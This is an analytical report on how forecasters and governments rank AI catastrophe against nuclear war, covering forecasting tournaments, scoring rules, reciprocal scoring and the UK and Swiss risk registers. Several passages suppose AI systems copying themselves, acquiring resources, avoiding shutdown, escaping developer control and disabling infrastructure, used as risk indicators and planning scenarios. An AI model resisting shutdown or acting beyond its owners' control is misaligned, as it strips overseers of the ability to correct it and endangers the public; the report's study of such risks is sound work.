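Who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives unusual attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Finishing took commitment, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks were too small to be worth forecasting, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

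Superforecasters expected more nuclear-armed states and larger stockpiles than the experts did, but they saw a lower chance that anyone would use the weapons. Only four nuclear experts answered the question on near-term use, so the difference on that question may not be real.

The two groups disagreed less about spending than about the odds. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of a hypothetical $50 billion, to be divided in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. They seem to have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money overall but that AI risk was underfunded.

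### Why so few people changed their minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's forecasts, though the organizers had hoped that months of paid argument would bring the groups together. The gap narrowed most clearly on human extinction from AI by 2100, where the difference between the medians fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times. In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger said that the change was statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but that a lot else was going on and the result shouldn't carry much weight.

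The quality of the debate varied a lot. In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's figures, a superforecaster replied that they were only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion ended there. Several participants later blamed the format, in which they wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates. One remembered often waiting more than a week for an answer, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory.

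Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this account. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run. The account fits less well with the superforecasters, whose reputations rest on being willing to update their forecasts, unless they too become less willing when the answer is decades away.

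The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), to test whether better conversations would reduce the disagreement. It brought together 22 people from the two extremes of opinion. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the project, and by the end they could largely explain each other's arguments, but their forecasts hardly changed. Poor communication was therefore probably not the main reason for the disagreement in 2022.

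The project also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' risk estimates closer together. One was an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from roughly 0.1% to 1%, still far below the worried group's. After accounting for how likely each event was, even the best question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

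The two groups were much closer on other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at 95% or more of economically important mental work. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a fall of at least half in the population. Much of the dispute is thus about when AI becomes dangerous. Such a skeptic could rank nuclear war above AI for this century but below it for the next few centuries.

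### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in regular waves. Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and kept the 10% definition of catastrophe. Participants made forecasts conditional on each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts.

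| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The main argument for the higher figures was that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some experts thought that smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective rules before an AI system could kill 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

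The columns differ by 8 percentage points for 2100, and comparing drivers of risk requires differences like this one. Faster AI progress may not explain the whole difference, since a world where AI advances quickly could differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between states. A matching figure for proliferation would require forecasts of nuclear catastrophe with and without new nuclear-armed states, not just the 2022 tournament's forecasts of how many such states there will be.

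Since the two scenarios are so far apart, an overall estimate depends on how likely each one is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance gets

$$0.25\times10\%+0.75\times2\%=4\%,$$

the same as the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for nuclear catastrophe. Reversing the two weights gives 8%, which was the nuclear experts' estimate. This ignores everything between slow and rapid, and it compares different people in different years, but it shows that a person's view of AI progress can be enough to decide which threat comes first.

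Wave 9 also asked how likely a catastrophe from any cause was by 2100. The median expert put the probability at 15% under rapid progress. The institute calculated AI's share of this risk for each respondent, which avoids the problem of comparing medians. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share saw the other dangers as substantial in their own right.

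These shares compare AI with all causes together, so they allow only a rough inference about how it ranks against nuclear war. Under rapid progress, AI accounts for 10 percentage points of the 15% total risk, leaving about 5 for everything else. That remainder includes pandemics and all other disasters as well as nuclear wars not directly caused by AI, so these experts probably rank AI first in this scenario. Under slow progress, AI's 2% risk is 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5 points for other causes, and nuclear war's part of that could be more or less than AI's 2%. The 13 nuclear experts in 2022 would have considered 5 points too low, since they gave nuclear weapons alone an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100.

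## How far the forecasts can be checked

One way to settle disagreements between forecasters is to see whose predictions come true. Researchers have now done this for some of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions and for many later forecasts about AI.

### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, this may just be one of the 20% of cases in which it wouldn't. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and average the results. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

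$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and eight of them happen. Eight forecasts score 0.04 and two score 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Answering 100% every time would have given 0.20. In general, if events of some kind happen with frequency $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

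$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

Nobody can avoid the first term, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Good forecasters differ only slightly on this scale. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

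### The 38 questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

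Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more, as shown by the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
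| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', so it favors the experts' view of AI progress by that factor. The results of the four tests aren't independent, because faster progress in language models probably explains most of the surprise on every test. Multiplying the four factors, which gives about 65, therefore overstates the evidence. Its true strength is somewhere between 3.7 and 65.

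Forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Superforecasters were closer on both questions.

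The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would also score well on catastrophe questions every year until a catastrophe happened.

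The participants who were most accurate on short-term questions did not agree about long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, but the results give little reason to trust either the worried or the skeptical participants more.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

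Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

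Some of the misses were very large. Todd expected AI systems to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but the systems reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. The best human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance of happening during the year as late as that summer, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

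Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for the hacking test Cybench was too low, at 62% compared with a result of 82%. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

AI systems have become good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from the institute's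 own leaderboard.

These comparisons use questions that resolve within months. In the spring, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. An AI system's skill at such questions is weak evidence that it can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. As the Millennium Prize forecast shows, AI forecasters can also make the same mistakes about AI progress as people do, so their agreement with human forecasts would support those forecasts less than it seems to.

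### What the errors mean for the ranking

Forecasting errors can change the ranking only if they affect some threats more than others, as an error in the AI forecast alone would. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and nuclear weapons a 4% chance, so doubling the AI figure would rank AI above nuclear weapons.

But the checks show that forecasters underestimated what AI can do, which is not the same as underestimating the harm it will cause. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires some advanced capability. Then

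$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{capability})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{capability}).$$

A forecaster who gives the capability a 30% chance of arriving by 2100, and catastrophe a 7% chance if it arrives, puts the overall risk at 2.1%. If recent progress convinces the forecaster that the capability is certain to arrive, the risk rises to 7% and AI moves ahead of nuclear weapons. But suppose the forecaster also notices that AI systems have become far more capable without doing nearly that much damage, and lowers the 7% to 3%. The overall risk is then 3%, and nuclear weapons stay first.

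The benchmark results provide evidence about the first factor and very little about the second. The forecasts for GDP and employment were accurate even though AI passed difficult tests years earlier than forecast, so early success on tests doesn't necessarily change the economy just as early. This doesn't show whether the same is true of catastrophic harm, which might come from a single system or a small group of people.

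The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project on AI risk gave low estimates even though they already thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all important mental work by 2100. Faster progress could still lead them to raise their estimates, because it would give AI more years to do harm. The checks are a good reason to raise the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of AI risk, but they don't show by how much.

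### Why years without a catastrophe settle so little

Superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 a 0.01% chance, and domain experts gave it 0.35%, which is 35 times as high. Suppose that none occurs. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.99% chance and the experts 99.65%, so the evidence favors the superforecasters by a factor of only

$$\frac{0.9999}{0.9965}\approx1.003.$$

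Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two sets of figures would end up 50.09% confident in the superforecasters'. The ratio would reach 10 to 1 only after about 680 periods of this length, or more than 5,000 years, without a catastrophe.

A catastrophe would favor the experts by 35 to 1, but the two groups' Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 0.9998 for the superforecasters and 0.993 for the experts, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It would clearly separate the two groups after a catastrophe, but not if no catastrophe occurred.

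Waiting until 2100 would help only a little in checking the forecasts. Based on the tournament's estimates for that date, the absence of an AI catastrophe would favor the superforecasters by a factor of 1.11, and the absence of a nuclear catastrophe would favor them by a factor of 1.04.

The ranking of the two threats is even harder to test than the probability of each. Suppose one person gives AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and nuclear weapons 4%, while another gives AI 4% and nuclear weapons 2%. If the two risks are independent, both people give a 94% chance that neither catastrophe happens, so if neither does, the outcome provides no evidence about who ranked the threats correctly.

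Forecasts of probabilities this low may also be inaccurate, whatever their subject. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode, Karger said that researchers don't know how to elicit good forecasts of low-probability events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

For dates after 2030, the tournament's organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why this could produce honest and careful answers. They divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look hard for the truth, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

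When forecasters are rewarded for matching each other's answers, how carefully they work depends on what they expect of each other. In the researchers' example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. They will settle on the careful answer if they know that at least one of them always works hard and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number. Forecasters may not expect that agreement on AI risk, since people who studied the subject for months still disagreed enormously.

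Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win bonuses for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups had almost the same median error, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

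This is good evidence that scoring people on how well they match other forecasts can motivate them about as well as scoring them on accuracy. But the forecasts ran for less than a month, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the experiment was closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. Participants tried to match proven experts, whereas in reciprocal scoring groups of forecasters predict each other.

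Reciprocal scoring has a more serious problem when all the forecasters share a mistake. Suppose the organizers had used it for the Mathematical Olympiad question, and one participant privately gave AI a 40% chance of reaching gold by 2025. An answer of about 2%, matching the superforecasters, would have scored higher than 40%, even though 40% was the better forecast. Karger and colleagues recognize the danger and argue that strong forecasters are unlikely to share a bias, but the superforecasters seem to have shared one about AI progress.

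In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have understood the arguments better, which would be a reason to trust them. But the pattern could also appear if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 2%, and two people each assume that everyone shares their view. The one who believes 2% will score perfectly and the one who believes 20% will score badly, although neither knows what the others think. The participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried everyone else was.

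The finding therefore shows who knew the group's opinions, but not whose risk estimates were right. It also has limited use for ranking the threats. If the better predictors gave lower figures for both AI and nuclear weapons, trusting them would lower both estimates but might not change which threat ranks first.

### Early indicators and conditional trees

Another way to check the forecasts sooner is to find earlier events to which people with different views assign different probabilities. One of the tournament's questions asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happens, the evidence will favor the experts by 9 to 1, and if it doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. Either result would be more informative than reaching 2030 without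 a catastrophe, but only about AI's capability.

Even the best indicator in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project would do little to bring the two sides' risk estimates closer. The evaluator's finding about self-copying AI systems would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of appearing by 2030. If it doesn't appear, which they consider 99% likely, they should lower their estimate only slightly, to about 0.09%, to be consistent.

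An indicator can also inform estimates of AI risk without helping to rank that risk against other threats. Karger told Rodriguez that a war of at least a year between major powers by 2030 would greatly change the worried group's estimate of AI risk. Such a war would also make nuclear catastrophe more likely.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with a way to find better indicators, described in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a simplified network of possible events and their probabilities. An expert names an event that could happen soon, estimates its probability, and then estimates the long-term risk both if it happens and if it doesn't. Each branch can split again at a later event.

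A tree could cover two threats at once, as in this invented case.

| Serious damage from an AI system escaping its developer's control by 2030 | Probability | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Doesn't happen | 80% | 3% | 5% |
| Average | | 5% | 5% |

This forecaster starts by rating the two threats equally but will rank one above the other by 2030. One simple measure of an indicator's value is how far it should move the estimate on average, which here is 3.2 percentage points for AI. A more dramatic event that would raise the AI estimate from 5% to 30%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would move it by only about half a point on average. Trees like this can therefore help researchers choose questions worth asking.

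Observers can check in 2030 whether the event happened, but not whether 13% was the right estimate of the risk that follows. Trees make it clearer what would change someone's mind, but they don't show that the change would be correct.

Conditional forecasts also don't necessarily measure causes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still expect more deaths in a world with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when the disease is spreading fast. The researchers suggest asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Similarly, to estimate how much an AI race adds to risk, an analyst would need to ask what would happen if the race started or stopped while other conditions, such as hostility between states, stayed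 the same.

AI systems could in principle work through trees with many more branches than people can manage. Alexander mentions cases with ten variables and about a thousand combinations. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute are now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. They can load a saved game, change one decision, and replay it as many times as they like to see how the outcomes differ.

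## National risk registers and threat assessments

Several governments publish official lists of threats, and some score every threat on the same scales. The British list, one of the most detailed, puts a nuclear war between other countries in the same category as floods and heatwaves, and has no entry for AI.

### How the UK scores 95 risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on July 14. It is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and its main readers are emergency planners, businesses and charities. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks, of which 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. The risks include pandemics, terrorist attacks, power cuts and heavy snow.

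Each risk has an owner, usually a government department. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The owner then estimates how likely this scenario is to happen at least once within a set period, and how much harm it would do. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local government challenge the results.

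The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious risks such as cyberattacks over two, because malicious threats can change much faster. Departments estimate the likelihood of floods or accidents from data and models. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the targets, and turn the result into a percentage. Both kinds of risk then go on one matrix, with five bands for likelihood and five for impact.

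| Score | Likelihood within the horizon | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The figures for deaths and costs are examples from the 2025 edition. Departments score harm to human welfare, the economy, essential services, the environment, security, international relations and public behavior, then combine the seven scores into one. The result therefore depends on how much weight each dimension gets.

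The threshold for "catastrophic" is far lower here than in the forecasting tournaments. More than 1,000 deaths get the top score of 5 for fatalities, while the tournaments required about 800 million. A pandemic that killed 5,000 people in Britain would therefore get the same score for deaths as one that killed five million.

Each entry also describes a single scenario, so it gives only one point on the hazard's exceedance curve, which shows how likely the harm is to exceed each level of severity. The government chooses a scenario that is useful for planning and deliberately leaves out the most extreme ones. This is reasonable for a hospital deciding how many beds it might need, but most of the disagreement about AI and nuclear weapons concerns those extremes.

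### Nuclear war abroad, next to floods and heatwaves

Risk 65 in the 2026 register is "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies", in which one state misreads another's intentions and launches a nuclear strike. The matrix rates its likelihood at 1–5% and its impact as significant. The same cell contains heatwaves, three kinds of flooding, a failure of the gas supply and conventional attacks on infrastructure. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen ranks higher on both scales, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact.

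The entry has changed over the last three editions.

| Edition | Countries outside the conflict by definition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The UK | 5–25% | Significant |
| 2025 | The UK and its allies | 5–25% | Significant |
| 2026 | The UK and its allies | 1–5% | Significant |

The UK government's *National Risk Register* changed its nuclear war scenario more than the scenario's scores between the 2023 and 2025 editions. In the 2023 edition, two states fight a limited nuclear war with catastrophic effects on their region. Fallout and a changed climate cause famine, and food prices in Britain rise dramatically. The 2025 edition keeps the limited war but drops the famine. The remaining effects on Britain are economic disruption, the need to help British citizens in the region, a possible rise in migration, and tension between communities with ties to the countries at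 war.

Removing a famine from the scenario did not change the scenario's impact score, and the 2025 edition's table of key changes doesn't list the removal. By most measures of harm, a famine like the ones Xia and colleagues modeled would make an enormous difference.

The main explanation is that the 2023 scoring method focuses "primarily on domestic impacts", even for events abroad, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Even in Xia and colleagues' smallest India–Pakistan war scenario, direct deaths would be about 27,000 times the threshold for the register's top band. Few of those deaths would be in Britain, so the score mostly reflects trade, migration and the cost of helping.

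This focus can change the ranking substantially. The 2025 edition rated a radiation release from an overseas nuclear site as catastrophic, one band above a nuclear war overseas. A nearby reactor accident could spread contamination over Britain, while a limited war in South Asia might spread much less there. That order could be reasonable for British emergency planning, but it would be wrong as a ranking of harm to the world.

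The entry does give planners practical guidance, which is to prepare for more refugees and to keep staff who can measure radiation. Local planners use it too. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), which plans for emergencies in an English county, lists nuclear miscalculation abroad a few lines below plant pests, public disorder and strikes.

It is harder to explain why the likelihood fell in 2026. The guide's summary of changes doesn't mention this entry and attributes changes in general to new risks, better understanding and the government's efforts to prevent or deter threats. The size of the fall is also unclear because the bands are wide. A drop from 6% to 4% would move the estimate down one band, and so would a drop from 20% to 2%.

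The new band of 1–5% can be compared roughly with other estimates of nuclear risk. A war that starts by mistake is neither clearly malicious nor clearly an accident, so either the five-year or the two-year horizon might apply. The band is equivalent to about 0.2–1% a year over five years, or 0.5–2.5% a year over two. Laplace's rule of succession gave 1.2% a year for any nuclear use in war, which is just above the first range and inside the second.

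But the register's figure covers only part of nuclear risk, because the public version omits the nuclear wars that would probably harm Britain most. The entry excludes a war between Russia and the United States because it would involve a British ally. It also excludes a nuclear attack on Britain, which the government covers in a separate, classified scenario. Even the position of a conventional attack on Britain in the risk matrix is secret, according to the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*.

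### Why AI has no cell

The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are sudden, time-bound events, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous pressures that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. The government classes climate change, antibiotic resistance and the evolving effects of AI as chronic. It removed chronic risks from its national risk register in 2023 and has since assessed them separately.

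The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including AI, climate change, fraud, plant pests and skills shortages. The government uses a separate method for these risks because, according to the analysis, they are systemic and long-lasting, which makes estimates of probability and impact less effective.

For each risk, officials gathered evidence about the present, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. They did not plot the 26 risks on a matrix, and the list does not rank AI against the others. AI appears in the technology group, beside cybersecurity threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few global technology companies.

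The document also explains how organizations can run their own exercises. A company might pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write a story about how they could combine. In the example, AI helps criminals design better ransomware while a shortage of skilled workers leaves many firms unable to defend themselves. Participants then follow the story up to 20 years ahead and decide what to do now.

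Facilitators should not reject any idea as too improbable, but they should redirect a discussion that becomes too utopian or dystopian, since the real future will most likely be a mixture of the two. This is good advice for a company planning its staffing, but it prepares people poorly for judging extinction risk, where they have to estimate how likely the dystopian extreme is.

AI still affects the register indirectly. Whenever the government updates the register, the owner of each acute risk has to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, could make that risk worse. According to the 2026 guide, AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out.

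The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added cyberattacks on data centers, water companies and police systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, all three have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, meaning up to 200 deaths. Several things besides AI explain these additions, including reported attacks on water companies and growing dependence on computer systems.

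Pashby (2026), in *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, reported that the register now describes AI-enhanced cyberattacks on civil nuclear power plants. Such an attack is both an AI risk and a nuclear risk, although it does not involve nuclear weapons.

In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to this, but replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register. That register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss of control. Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for loss-of-control scenarios, so his answer doesn't show how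 the government would rank them against a flood or a nuclear war.

### The case for leaving AI off the matrix

A separate method for AI has some advantages. Much of the harm from AI would come through events that already have entries in the register. If criminals used AI to shut down a water company, Kaplan and Garrick's rule against double counting would favor listing the attack only in the entry for water supply.

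This also suits the register's purpose. The government uses it to prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of electricity, rather than to list every possible disaster. A town without water needs tankers whether the cause was a burst pipe, a human hacker or an AI system.

A scored entry also needs evidence. Guidance for the classified assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives insufficient evidence as a reason to leave a risk out. There is no record or model that could supply a probability for loss of control over AI. Plotting it as a dot on a matrix might make a guess look like a measurement, even though the register draws lines around its dots to show uncertainty.

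Some security officials also say that AI mainly makes other threats worse. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, quotes the director of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, as saying that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons. On that view, AI is more like nuclear proliferation than nuclear war, and neither AI nor proliferation belongs on a list of events.

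### The case for an entry

The chronic label fits some AI risks much better than others. Lost jobs and a slow decline in people's ability to check what AI systems do could build up over years. But Chin's list of AI risks includes sudden as well as gradual loss of control. If an AI system copied itself across many data centers and began disabling infrastructure, the government would need an emergency response within hours, which would make this an acute risk by the government's own definition.

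Preparations for common consequences, such as water tankers and hospital beds, would still be useful, but officials would also have to decide who can order a data center to shut down, how to communicate if networks are unsafe, and which foreign governments to call. A register entry would give one department the job of writing a scenario and listing the capabilities needed. The technology department may already be doing this through its AI register, but local planners and businesses work from the national register.

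Lack of evidence is also a weaker objection to publishing a loss-of-control scenario than it seems. Estimates of malicious risks rely heavily on judgment, and some of those risks are rare events with little record. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from its review of the government's method, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. The government could publish a loss-of-control scenario with a wide range for its likelihood, or with no likelihood estimate.

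Forecasts could give a first idea of where such an entry would go. An AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity would score 5 for impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 median expert forecasts for 2030 would put its likelihood in the lowest band if AI progress is slow (0.08%) and on the line between the second and third bands if progress is rapid (1%).

The UK's National Risk Register could include an AI catastrophe even if officials judged it unlikely, because the register already has catastrophic risks in its lowest likelihood band. In the 2025 edition, these were radiation releases from nuclear sites in Britain and overseas. A scenario closer to the register's threshold of 1,000 deaths for a catastrophic risk would be more likely than one that killed 10% of humanity, perhaps much more likely, and would be more useful to planners. Either scenario would leave out some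 AI risks. Officials would also need to revise the estimate often because AI risks change quickly, which is the same reason the government gives malicious risks a two-year horizon.

Spreading AI's effects across other entries also hides its total contribution. Suppose AI doubles the likelihood of ten independent cyber risks from 6% to 12% each. Every entry stays in the 5–25% band, so none moves on the matrix. But the chance that at least one happens rises from 46% to 72%. To see this increase, a reader would need estimates with and without AI, which the register doesn't provide.

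The best arrangement is probably a mixture. AI's effects on cyberattacks, weapons and fraud belong in the entries for those threats, and a slow loss of human influence suits the method used for chronic risks. A sudden loss of control is different enough from the existing scenarios to deserve its own entry. This would still not produce a global ranking of AI against nuclear war, because the government would score both mainly by their effects on Britain.

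AI has no cell in the UK government's public risk matrix because of how the government classifies it. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that the government considers AI less dangerous than heatwaves, and it doesn't show that the government thinks AI is too dangerous to score. A nuclear attack on Britain is also missing, because of secrecy, so the public can't use the matrix for the comparison most people have in mind, between AI and nuclear attack.

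### Switzerland's separate chart for deliberate acts

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection analyzed 44 hazards in its 2020 national assessment. It charted natural disasters and accidents by how often they were expected to happen and how much damage they would do. A long electricity shortage, an influenza pandemic and a failure of the mobile phone network were among the greatest risks.

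For deliberate acts such as terrorist attacks, the Swiss analysts judged plausibility instead of frequency and used a separate chart, because an attacker's decisions don't follow a stable rate as floods roughly do. The British method expresses both kinds of risk as percentages, which lets readers compare a cyberattack with a storm but also makes the two estimates look equally well founded.

AI was not one of the 44 hazards the Swiss office assessed. If the office added it, analysts would have to decide whether to chart it with deliberate acts or with accidents. A terrorist attack on a power grid using AI would clearly be a deliberate act, and a blackout caused by a programming mistake in an AI system would be an accident. An AI system that pursued its own goals against its owner's wishes would not fit either category very well.

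The Swiss assessment ranks hazards within each of its two charts but gives no common measure of likelihood across them. This is more cautious than the British approach but less useful to someone who has to divide one budget between floods and terrorism.

### Threats in words

US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment in narrative form, so it can explain why a development worries officials without estimating how many people it might kill. The 2026 edition describes hostile states, armed groups, weapons and technologies without placing them on a common scale. It treats AI largely as a technology that rival states compete over and can use in war or cyber operations. It discusses nuclear weapons mainly in connection with the countries that have or want them.

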